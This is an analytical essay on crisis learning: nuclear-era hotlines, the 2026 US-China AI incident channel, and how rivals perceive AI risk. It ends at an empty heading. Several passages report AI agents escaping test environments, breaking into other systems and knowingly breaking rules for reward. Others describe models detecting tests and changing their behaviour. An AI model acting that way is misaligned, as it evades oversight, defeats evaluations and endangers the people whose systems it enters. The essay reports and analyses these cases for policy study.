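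Even without a reliable estimate of the risk of nuclear war, we can work out how much survival should change our view of it. If each of five crises (the Berlin blockade, the later Berlin crisis, Cuba, 1973 and 1983) carried a 2 per cent chance of nuclear war, the chance of getting through all five would be 0.98 to the fifth power, or about 90 per cent. If each carried a 20 per cent chance, it would be about 33 per cent. Survival is therefore less than three times as likely at the lower risk as at the higher one.

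That is weak evidence. Someone who began by thinking the two views equally likely should now be about 73 per cent confident in the safer one. That still leaves a more than one-in-four chance that every crisis carried a one-in-five risk of nuclear war. It would take about fifteen such crises without nuclear war to favour the safer view by twenty to one.

Survival alone cannot show whether governments learned from the crises. Suppose the risk of nuclear war fell from one crisis to the next, from 20 per cent to 10, 5, 2 and 1. The chance of surviving all five would be 66 per cent. It would also be 66 per cent if governments had grown more reckless and the same risks had come in the opposite order.

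A further difficulty is that a nuclear war might have killed the people who would now be asking the question. If it had killed all of them, anyone able to ask would find that there had been no war, however dangerous the crises were. On this reasoning, survival is no evidence for either view. A real war would probably have left some people alive, so survival is still some evidence, but weaker. If the war left half as many people to ask, the safer view's advantage would fall from 2.8 to one to about 1.9 to one. If it left a tenth as many, the advantage would fall to about 1.2 to one.

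Some would reject this correction, arguing that we are more likely to be alive to ask the question if the world was safe. That argument restores the original figure. With or without the correction, the advantage is at most three to one.

### Evidence that does not depend on survival

Better evidence of learning would be a procedure that a government changed because of a crisis, or a private record of a leader coming to think differently. The best evidence would be different conduct in a similar situation later. The amount of such evidence varies a good deal from crisis to crisis.

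| Episode | Changed procedures | Private records | Later conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin, 1948–61 | Staged American plans, which partly reflected earlier beliefs | Little from the Soviet side except recollections | Kennedy refused fighter escorts in 1962, but Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba |
| Cuba, 1962 | Hotline and test ban | Minutes of Khrushchev's talk with Novotný | No more Soviet deadlines over Berlin |
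| The 1973 alert | None on alerts | Andropov's letter shows alarm, but no new belief | No major American alert until 2001, perhaps because Soviet forces had grown |
| False alarms, 1979–80 | New test site, message format and SAC instructions | Brown expected more alarms and still trusted the safeguards | SAC repeated its response on 6 June |
| The 1983 war scare | Notices of missile launches, though years later and for several reasons | Reagan's diary | Reagan reassured Moscow in 1984 |

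Cuba is the strongest case for learning, which can explain the hotline when deterrence and luck cannot. Deterrence had given both governments a reason to avoid war well before 1962. Washington had already proposed a direct line in April that year, but Moscow agreed to one separate from its disarmament programme only after the crisis. The balance of forces does not explain the change, because the United States was still far ahead in 1963. Luck may explain why the two governments got through October 1962, but not why they signed the hotline agreement in June 1963.

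Learning explains much less about why neither side chose war. Deterrence is enough to explain that, and it may also be enough to explain why both sides were cautious in 1973.

The false alarms come closest to a controlled comparison, because the same organisations faced nearly the same problem several times. In 2012 the National Security Archive noted that NORAD launched fighters in November 1979 but not in June 1980, and inferred that NORAD had learned something. That inference is doubtful, because NORAD's own screens showed many missiles in November and none in June. SAC's screens did show missiles on both 3 and 6 June, and SAC responded the same way both times.

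The years after 1980 look better, although GAO reported in 1985 that the false events "have not stopped" and found no evidence that Congress was getting the quarterly progress reports GAO had recommended. According to Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who studied nuclear command systems, the failures that followed did not lead to alerts.

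## The United States and China: crisis habits and the AI incident channel of 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to create a line for warning each other about serious AI incidents. They already had a direct line between their presidents, another between their defence ministries, and rules for ships and aircraft that meet at sea. Like Washington and Moscow, they had set up most of these after a crisis. But when American officials tried to telephone at the height of crises in 1999, 2001 and 2023, Chinese officials would not talk to them.

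### Four crises and the telephone

In March 1996 China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan's main ports, shortly before the island's first direct presidential election. Washington sent two aircraft carrier groups, and William Perry, the defense secretary, warned a visiting Chinese official of grave consequences if a missile hit Taiwan. The tests ended, and Lee Teng-hui, the president Beijing had hoped to weaken, won easily. Many Americans concluded that a show of force works on China. Chinese commanders decided they needed to be able to keep carriers away, and China went on to buy Russian destroyers and develop a ballistic missile that can hit ships. China had been modernising its military since the Gulf War of 1991, so the crisis probably sped up existing policy, as the Cuban missile crisis did with the Soviet missile build-up.

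In 1998 the United States and China opened a hotline between their presidents and agreed to hold regular talks on safety at sea. The naval agreement was much looser than the Soviet-American one of 1972 and gave captains no rules to follow.

The presidential hotline was a year old when an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia. Three Chinese journalists died. The CIA had chosen the target but mistook the embassy for it, partly because its maps were out of date. President Clinton tried to telephone the Chinese president, Jiang Zemin, who did not take a call for about a week. By then crowds had stoned the American embassy in Beijing, and China had suspended military contacts. Washington later paid for the building and compensated the families, but many Chinese never believed the bombing was an accident.

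On 1 April 2001 an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided about 70 miles off Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged EP-3 landed at a Chinese air base with its crew of 24. American officials spent hours trying to reach someone in the Chinese armed forces. China released the crew after eleven days, after the American ambassador signed a letter saying Washington was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for landing without permission. Each government could then explain the letter to its own public in its own way. The surveillance flights resumed within weeks.

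The defence ministries got their own telephone link in 2008. In 2014 they agreed to notify each other of major military activities and to follow rules for encounters between ships, and they added rules for aircraft a year later. One of the better uses of a military channel came in October 2020 and again in January 2021, when General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told his Chinese counterpart that no American attack was coming. He later told Congress that intelligence had persuaded him the Chinese feared one. In 1983 Reagan wrote of the Soviets that "we ought to tell them" much the same thing, but he took two months to do it, in a speech. Milley's calls show that Chinese officers will talk when the subject is American intentions and nobody has died.

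The next test, on 4 February 2023, went worse. An American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States, and Lloyd Austin, the defense secretary, immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. The Chinese defense ministry refused. China had already cancelled several sets of military talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. Biden later said he thought Xi Jinping had not known where the balloon was. If that guess was right, Chinese officials may have had nothing to tell Austin.

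The two governments have learned something from these crises. They settled two deadly incidents through apologies, payments and careful wording, and they wrote rules that make collisions less likely. This is simple learning, since China still wants the American ships and planes to leave and the United States still intends to stay. But they have not developed a habit of talking in the first hours of a crisis, when each side knows least about what the other is doing.

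### Why Beijing distrusts hotlines

China's defence ministry said it had turned down Austin's call in 2023 because the Americans had used force and so had not created a proper atmosphere for talking. Chinese officials do not describe that year's silence as a breakdown. Washington considers a hotline most useful when relations are at their worst, but in China's view a channel depends on a decent relationship, and a government that has just done wrong should not expect to use it.

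Chinese officials also object that the United States creates the danger. Li Shangfu, then China's defence minister, told a conference in Singapore in June 2023 that foreign warships and military aircraft could prevent accidents by staying away from China's coasts. On this view, rules for safe encounters let the Americans keep taking risks in more comfort. American officials have heard such rules compared to giving a speeding driver a seat belt. Qin Gang, the foreign minister, made a similar point that March about "guardrails", the Biden administration's word for such measures. He said that Washington really wanted China not to respond when the United States attacked or slandered it, and that no guardrail would prevent a derailment if the Americans did not brake.

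The seat-belt argument is stronger than it sounds to Western readers, because making confrontations safer can tempt a government into more of them. In 1971 Kissinger used the hotline to keep up pressure on the Soviets, and in 1973 American officials were so sure that Moscow did not want war that they put their nuclear forces on alert. But refusing safeguards is a gamble. It relies on the fear of an accident to restrain the Americans, and an accident may happen anyway, as it did in 2001, when a Chinese pilot died.

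Many Western analysts suspect a simpler reason, which is that Chinese officers may not be allowed to speak to foreigners until the party leadership has settled on a position, and that takes days. Both explanations could be true. If American patrols are the cause, a line for AI incidents might avoid the problem, but if the cause is the way decisions reach the top in Beijing, any new line will have the same problem.

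### From Geneva to the White House

American and Chinese officials held their first meeting devoted to AI risk in Geneva on 14 May 2024, as Biden and Xi had agreed the previous November. The White House and the State Department led the American delegation, and the foreign ministry led the Chinese one. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their industry. The two governments issued no joint statement and did not hold a second session before Biden left office.

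The one agreement of those years was very narrow. In July 2024 China suspended arms control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan. Four months later, at their last meeting, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Neither government gave up much by promising this, since neither is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision. The promise was also almost impossible to verify, unlike the test ban of 1963. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, finds similar language in the Chinese government's account of the September 2026 summit, which affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control".

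Trump restarted the AI talks with China. After his visit to Beijing in May 2026, a foreign ministry spokesman confirmed that Trump and Xi had agreed on a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). A commentary from Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, credited the summit with bringing AI into "a more pragmatic framework". The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* was less favorable, describing the new trade and investment boards as "a management device" that did not cover AI, advanced chips or Taiwan.

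The United States and China resumed discussing AI through their trade talks. On 20 September, days before Xi's state visit to Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Bessent said he wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency". According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the Chinese commerce ministry called the session the first dialogue on AI under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, a count that excluded the earlier talks in Geneva.

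The summit ended on 25 September. The White House fact sheet listed a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with its next exchange by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". By then the administration was using "super intelligence" for AI of every kind. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term. The Chinese announcement, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), lists the same dialogue and channel but calls the technology artificial intelligence throughout.

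The two governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs in the summit but quoted analysts who valued the new working groups. The military promise got less attention than the AI channel but may matter more. The telephone that nobody answered in 2023 was a military one, and a clash involving AI would probably reach the two armed forces before the finance ministries.

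### The ship that American forces nearly boarded

Two days before the New York talks, CNN reported that American forces in the Middle East had come close to boarding a Chinese vessel earlier in 2026 (relayed in The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026). Intelligence prepared with the help of AI had wrongly indicated that the ship was carrying components for nuclear weapons. CNN relied on four anonymous sources.

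A Chinese commentary, Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), retells the story in more detail. An analyst working for American special operations forces had used a chatbot, which produced a report that the ship was taking the components to Iran. Aircraft took off and a boarding party assembled. Then a senior analyst reread the report and concluded that it was unfounded. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese spokesman said he was not familiar with the matter.

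Huxiu suggests that the near miss led to the channel, since CNN reported it on the 18th, the talks took place on the 20th, and the announcement came on the 26th. This is possible but far from proven. Neither government has linked the two, and Trump and Xi had already agreed to an AI dialogue in May. American officials may have known about the ship by then, since the incident happened in the spring, but it is unclear whether Chinese officials knew anything before CNN's report. Both sides can learn from a near miss only if both know about it, and Washington learned of the Soviet torpedoes off Cuba decades too late for that knowledge to influence the hotline.

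The case also gives little support for the AI incident channel. The mistake arose within the American forces, who corrected it themselves. Nobody would have called Beijing to report the chatbot's error, because the people who believed the chatbot didn't know it was wrong. A call to ask what the ship was carrying might have helped, if somebody in Beijing had known and the Americans had believed the answer, but that is a use for the military line.

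### Who answers, and what counts as an incident

The 1963 hotline needed no definition of a crisis because the American and Soviet leaders could use it for any purpose. Operators kept it running day and night and tested it every hour, so both governments knew it worked long before the first serious message in 1967.

The AI channel has a different purpose, which Bessent described as alerting the other side to serious incidents. That makes it less like the hotline than like the 1971 accidents agreement, which required Washington and Moscow to warn each other of unexplained nuclear incidents. Such a channel needs a definition of a serious incident, and the governments have not published one. Berkowitz pointed out in September that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November,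 but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Huxiu identifies Bessent as the American lead but finds no Chinese body that has clearly taken responsibility for the line. Asked on 8 October when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning referred the question to "the competent department" without naming it, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. This may just be bureaucratic caution, but it is also a bad sign, because the line is useful only if someone answers it.

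The reporting threshold matters because AI incidents are common. According to Huxiu, the British research group CLTR had recorded 1,664 cases of AI systems escaping control by August 2026, including 306 in July. If the two sides reported every such case, important warnings would be easy to miss. If each reports only what it privately considers a serious threat to national security, either can stay silent and claim to have kept the agreement. Huxiu describes the threshold as the main open disagreement. China insists on reciprocity and does not want Washington to decide alone what counts.

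A government that reports an incident also admits that it had one. Beijing could cite an American warning as proof that American laboratories are reckless, and Washington could cite a Chinese one as a reason for tighter controls on chips. Companies build the most advanced systems in both countries, so a government may learn of an accident late, or hear only the company's preferred account.

The most valuable message would probably be short. Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American company's test and breaks into a Chinese power utility. In Beijing this would look like an American attack. A quick message that the agent was American, that nobody had ordered the intrusion and that engineers were shutting it down could prevent retaliation. A similar message about Maultsby's U-2 would have helped Khrushchev. But a government that had ordered the attack would send the same message, and the Chinese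 would have to decide whether to believe it. In 1999 they did not believe the American explanation, although it was true. A few years of accurate, routine notices about small incidents would make a notice about a frightening incident more credible, which is the best reason to start with a low threshold for reporting.

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, argue for regular contact before anything goes wrong. Gilad Abiri, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), calls the channel a good first step but objects that it operates only after an incident. Abiri wants the two governments to next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system.

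The dialogue and the channel will not slow AI development in either country or change which is ahead, and neither includes enforcement or verification. Lonergan therefore classes them as confidence-building measures, which might keep an accident from escalating, rather than as arms control. Lonergan thinks the Cold War record of such measures offers useful lessons, though the present rivalry and the technology itself raise new difficulties.

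This seems right, and it makes the channel's modest scope easier to defend, because neither leader had to give up the AI race to agree to it. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan calls for seizing the "commanding heights" of science and technology. The naval agreement of 1972 also required little of Washington and Moscow, but it gave captains definite rules and brought the navies together every year, and the AI channel has no equivalent of either yet.

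### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans. He counted the agreement among the trip's major achievements, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

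Bessent gave two versions of the rule. One says humans should be involved "in any military decisions that SI makes", and the other says no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved. The second is much narrower, since it would allow a drone to choose its own targets once a human had started the operation. Neither version specifies what the human has to do. In the case of the Chinese ship, people were involved at every step. One stopped the boarding, but others had believed the report and sent up the aircraft.

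The Chinese account does not contain this rule. *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), the official readout, reports that Xi called on the two countries to communicate more, guard against AI's risks and keep AI under human control at all times. It does not cover military operations or the incident channel. The only new commitment it records is a plan of action for "constructive strategic stability", the leaders' phrase for the whole relationship. The term "super intelligence" appears once, after farm products and energy in a list of areas where Trump wanted more cooperation.

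Xi's formula could include military decisions, and he may have agreed to more in the meeting than his officials published. Bessent had no obvious reason to invent the agreement, but he did have a reason to make the trip sound productive. So far, the two sides have produced an American report of a shared rule and a Chinese statement of a general principle, which falls short of shared learning. A one-sentence joint text would settle whether both governments accept the rule, as the 2024 sentence did for nuclear weapons.

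It is also unclear whether the November session of the dialogue took place. On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). On 24 November Caixin still described the session as due that month, but by early December neither government appeared to have announced that it had taken place. Officials may have met quietly, or Washington may count the leaders' own conversation as the session, because the fact sheet had promised only an "exchange". The two governments may also have missed the date, which was the first they had set themselves.

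### Rules with China, but not for the world

Trump's position is unclear. When he agreed to the channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. In Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasted this with Xi's call for human control. A day later he told reporters in Washington that he and Xi had agreed to draw up AI safety rules together, according to *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026) by the Russian state agency Sputnik. These statements are consistent if Trump objects to rules that other countries write but not to an arrangement between the two strongest countries. The superpowers had a similar preference in the 1960s, when they found it easiest to agree on a treaty that mainly restrained third countries.

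In the same week, on 16 November, the Commerce Department announced tighter limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. The limits also cover data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power. About a week later Washington blacklisted Megaspeed and other Southeast Asian firms, Caixin reported. Jamieson Greer, the American trade representative, had kept chip controls off the agenda in September. According to Huxiu, the incident line deals with accidents, not with the competition over AI.

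Bessent told CNBC that human involvement in military operations had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks. In this view, the danger from AI comes mostly from China. Xi's officials probably hear it much as Qin heard talk of guardrails, as a request to stay calm while the other side keeps pushing. Competition alone need not ruin the channel, since Washington and Moscow signed agreements while they were building more missiles, although the Soviet Union did not depend on American factories for missile parts.

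### Learning, or talk?

The hopeful interpretation is that the two governments are setting up a channel before a crisis, whereas Washington and Moscow did so only after one. Trump and Xi agreed to theirs without a prior public confrontation over AI. They could learn from the Cold War, as India and Pakistan could when they met at Lahore in 1999.

The Lahore Declaration is a discouraging precedent, since Pakistani soldiers were across the Line of Control within months. There is also little evidence that beliefs have changed in Washington or Beijing. By 2024 both governments were already talking about human control of dangerous weapons. Since then they have issued declarations, named a dialogue and planned a channel, but there is no known order, procedure or budget. No leader has described being frightened by an AI incident, and neither government will discuss the one near miss between the two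 countries. The present evidence shows only useful talk, which no crisis has tested.

The channel also depends heavily on Trump and Xi. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, quotes Trump as telling Xi that as long as the two of them were in charge, "we are never going to have a problem". Kennedy and Khrushchev were both gone within fifteen months of opening their hotline, but it survived because operators kept testing it. Small steps would help more than another declaration. Each government could name an office and a duty officer, send a test message, or report an incident too minor to embarrass anyone.

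The next chance is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of the year. By July, Washington had trimmed the summit's agenda and was treating the event largely as a setting for that meeting, according to Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*. The items Reuters lists for the two leaders concern trade: tariff cuts on some $30 billion of imports from each side, and the future of a tariff truce that expires on 10 January 2027. The AI dialogue grew out of the same trade talks. That gives it access to Bessent and He, who can reach their presidents quickly, but also means a tariff dispute could stop it. China has cut off military and arms control talks over Taiwan twice since 2022, and it could suspend the AI channel more easily than those talks because the channel has no staff.

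## How danger becomes visible: nuclear explosions and disputed AI risk

Kennedy and Khrushchev disagreed about Berlin, Cuba and much else, but both knew roughly what a hydrogen bomb would do to a city, and each knew that the other knew. If only one of two rivals can see a danger, the other may take its caution for weakness or a trick. The legibility of a danger is how plainly rivals and ordinary people can see it, measure it and agree on it. The danger of nuclear weapons was much more legible than that of AI is now, but it was not fully legible in 1945. Scientists, protesters and one badly miscalculated test later made it much more so.

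### What anyone could see in 1945

On 6 August 1945 one aircraft dropped one bomb on Hiroshima. Estimates of the number killed by the end of that year range from about 70,000 to 140,000. Investigators soon arrived to measure the damage. They used the shadows that the flash had left on walls and roads to work out where the bomb had exploded. The British physicist William Penney estimated the force of the blast from objects it had crushed, such as petrol cans. In 1950 the American government published a handbook, *The Effects of Atomic Weapons*, which Soviet planners could also read.

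An essay for West Point's Modern War Institute describes the bomb's impact as instantaneous and "visible to all". According to research that Hatz reviews, the bomb also made proposals as bold as the Baruch Plan respectable for a few years.

Even so, people could deny or misread much of what had happened. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, played down radiation, telling a Senate committee that doctors considered it "a very pleasant way to die". Occupation censors kept many survivors' accounts from the Japanese public. Within two weeks of the bombing of Nagasaki, Stalin set up a crash programme to build his own bomb, then told a journalist in 1946 that atomic bombs frightened only people with weak nerves. He understood that the bomb destroyed cities, and concluded that he needed one.

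Washington also had trouble accepting evidence. When the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, American weather aircraft caught the radioactive debris on paper filters. According to the Modern War Institute essay, some senior officials still did not want to believe that the American nuclear monopoly was over, and accepted this only after seeing further intelligence.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected an explosion of about 6 megatons, but wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute very little. The explosion was 15 megatons, about a thousand times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. It threw up pulverised coral, which came down over the Pacific as radioactive ash. On Rongelap, an atoll about a hundred miles away, people suffered burns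 and nausea before the US Navy evacuated them two days later.

The ash also fell on the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat outside the danger zone that the Americans had declared. All 23 crew members became ill, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September.

Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told reporters on 31 March that the boat must have been inside the zone. He also told them that a hydrogen bomb could destroy any city, including New York. The commission did not publish its estimate of the fallout until February 1955, when it said that about 7,000 square miles had been dangerously contaminated. By then Japanese scientists had analysed the ash themselves. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist in London who had left the wartime bomb project, used their results to work out that much of the bomb's energy came from splitting uranium, which made it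 far dirtier than officials had implied.

Washington could classify its measurements, but it could not hide the fallout that the fishermen had brought home on their deck. More than 30 million Japanese signed petitions against nuclear weapons, and India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. In 1958 researchers in St Louis began collecting baby teeth and found that levels of strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, were rising. Parents could now worry about what fallout was doing to their children, which helped make a test ban popular in 1963. Building that support took almost ten years, and people who worked for neither superpower did much of the work.

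### What leaders said after their briefings

Georgi Malenkov, the Soviet premier, said publicly on 12 March 1954 that a new world war would destroy civilisation. Khrushchev and other colleagues thought this sounded weak, and within weeks Malenkov returned to the standard line that only capitalism would perish. At about the same time Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, and several colleagues drafted an article warning that a war with hydrogen bombs could end all life on Earth. The leadership did not publish it. Khrushchev had already lost sleep over his own briefing on nuclear weapons, yet when he pushed Malenkov out of office in 1955, he used the March statement against him.

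American leaders were just as shaken in private. In January 1956 Eisenhower heard an assessment of a Soviet attack and wrote in his diary that about 65 per cent of Americans would need medical care and most of them would have no chance of getting it. After a similar briefing in 1961, Kennedy told Dean Rusk, by Rusk's account, "And we call ourselves the human race." Reagan reacted in much the same way in 1983 to his own briefing and to a television film.

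These reactions are good evidence of shared factual learning, since leaders with opposite ideologies heard similar numbers and were horrified by them. But their horror did little to change the war plans. Eisenhower's administration later drew up SIOP-62, which called for a single attack on the whole communist bloc. The Malenkov affair also shows how badly public language can misrepresent private belief. An American who judged Soviet leaders by their speeches in 1955 would have underestimated their fear of nuclear war.

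### What stayed hidden or disputed

Even the American government, which knew the most about nuclear weapons, underestimated their effects for decades. Lynn Eden found in *Whole World on Fire* (2004) that American war planners counted the damage from blast but left out the damage from fire, though for large weapons fire could destroy an area two to five times as big. The planners thought fire was too unpredictable to calculate. Eden argues that they could have learned to predict it, but that the Air Force had organised its research around blast since the Second World War.

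Nuclear winter was more contentious. In 1983 five American scientists, including Carl Sagan, calculated that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to freeze much of the Northern Hemisphere. Other researchers replied in 1986 that the cooling would be milder, and the argument has never completely ended. Even so, Gorbachev said in 2000 that American and Soviet models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act.

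Not everyone accepted that a nuclear war had no winner. In 1980 Colin Gray and Keith Payne suggested in an article called "Victory Is Possible" that a good enough strategy might hold American deaths to about 20 million. A year earlier Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, had written in a military encyclopedia that the Soviet Union had objective possibilities of victory.

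So the bomb's danger was less obvious than people now tend to remember, but nobody on either side of these arguments doubted that one bomb could destroy a city. No one needed a climate model to know that, and it was probably enough to frighten Kennedy and Khrushchev in October 1962.

### Which danger?

AI has no comparable minimum, because people who call it dangerous often mean different things. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) distinguishes three dangers in an AI race: a rival could win it, the race could lead to war, or humanity could lose control of AI far more intelligent than people. Many officials worry most about a fourth danger, that criminals, terrorists or hostile states will misuse AI systems.

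These fears lead to different policies. A government worried about misuse will try to keep powerful models away from attackers, and it might find that its rival wants the same, as Washington and Moscow did with nuclear proliferation. One worried about war will want reliable communication. But a government that fears its rival's dominance has a reason to speed up, while one that fears losing control has a reason to want both sides to slow down. The nuclear powers also feared each other's superiority and built thousands of missiles because of it, but they at least agreed about what the missiles would do.

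Estimates of the likelihood vary just as widely. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers gave at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The survey asked whether such AI would appear, not whether it would cause a catastrophe, and it is now three years old, which is a long time in this field. They also quote Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023 and thought it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large risk to human survival or that it poses none. Trump was more confident, telling reporters in September 2026 that people warning about AI were "bringing up things that won't happen", according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026).

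Knopf points out that nobody could reliably estimate the chance of nuclear war either. But nuclear strategists could describe its immediate consequences, and mostly argued about how likely it was. Both the probability and the consequences of losing control of AI are disputed.

Rendall and colleagues think policymakers who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a preventive war over it. A vivid demonstration of the danger could therefore make the two governments more careful with their own systems but also more frightened of each other's.

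### Measured in what?

Investigators measured nuclear explosions in kilotons and fallout in roentgens. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI cannot be counted as easily as planes or missiles, and that existing assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Anyone who steals a finished model can copy it. Governments can count some inputs, such as advanced chips and data centres, but those counts measure how much computing a country can do and are a poor guide to how dangerous the results are.

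The most direct method is to test the model itself. But unlike a warhead, whose weight doesn't change under inspection, an advanced AI system can often detect a test and sometimes changes its behaviour in response. A reassuring result may therefore occur only because the model detected the test.

The Modern War Institute essay argues that neither rival is likely to have intelligence good enough to know when the other has reached superintelligence, and that even the country that built it might take time to realise. There will probably be no equivalent of the paper filters that detected the Soviet nuclear test in 1949. The essay also points out that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, have taken decades to spread, so even a very powerful system might have no single moment of impact comparable to Hiroshima. AI could still produce smaller and more specific shocks, and it has arguably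 produced three in 2026.

### Mythos and the software flaws

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that its unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that would have let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another flaw was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had tested five million times.

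This demonstration was unusually clear because an engineer can check a software flaw by reproducing it. The maintainers of the programs in these examples checked the flaws and fixed them.

Several organisations changed what they did. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave it to selected defenders, including its AI competitors Google and Microsoft. By June its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and finding flaws had become easier than fixing them. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power and water suppliers, and predicted that many other companies would have similar models within six to twelve months.

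The American government reacted less steadily. On 2 June Trump signed an order asking some companies to submit powerful models for voluntary review 30 days before release. Ferguson (2026) calls the order "watered-down" in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*. Ten days later the White House barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic responded by suspending both models for everyone, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). By October the company was offering a later version, Mythos 5.1, to security professionals it had vetted.

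A ban on foreign users treats the model as a weapon to keep from others. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) objects that this approach may divert money and attention from repairing vulnerable systems. This is a good objection, since other developers would soon have similar models whatever Washington did with this one.

Chinese officials also treated Mythos as a weapon. They feared that the United States could turn it against China, and resented that Anthropic would not give China access, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by The Next Web. Chinese writers were divided about Anthropic's motives and methods. One commentary translated in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* described the announcement as a bet that publicising the threat would get people to defend themselves, and said nobody yet knew whether it would work.

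Fortune (2026) reported that, after the American ban, the founder of the South Korean company Upstage called for his country to advance its own technology "as quickly as possible". Anthropic similarly wrote in April that the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead". Almost everyone accepted that the capability was real, and many inferred, as Stalin had in 1945, that their own side needed more of it.

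### Agents outside their test environments

In the summer of 2026, AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped test environments and broke into other computer systems. OpenAI published a technical report on one such incident, which involved the AI company Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a separate investigation, and the British government's AI Security Institute issued its own incident report. Rendall and colleagues cite all three as evidence that AI systems knowingly break the rules meant to constrain them when doing so earns a reward in training.

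Outside investigators matter here for the same reason Japanese chemists did in 1954. A rival government has little reason to trust a company's or another government's account of its own accident. METR and the British institute are not as neutral between Washington and Beijing as a Chinese official might want, but they were at least not judging their own work.

People still disagree about what the incidents mean. Archer and Suhendra state their position in the title of *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026), though they think AI still poses risks. The intrusions would be dangerous on either interpretation, since an agent inside a power company's network could do damage whether or not it had intentions. But the remedy depends on the interpretation, because better containment might be enough for a malfunction and would be much less reassuring if the system was looking for a way out.

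On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, publicly agreed, but no joint slowdown followed. Trump rejected the idea the next day.

The warnings drew attention in China, where policymakers had already been preparing for some of the same risks, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Chinese companies face these risks too. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes growing concern about Chinese agents and notes that a new safety framework from Beijing warns of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI. But Beijing has also dismissed some of the American warnings as "fearmongering" meant to hold China back, and suspecting a rival of exaggerating an accident makes it difficult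 to learn from it.

### OpenAI stops and restarts

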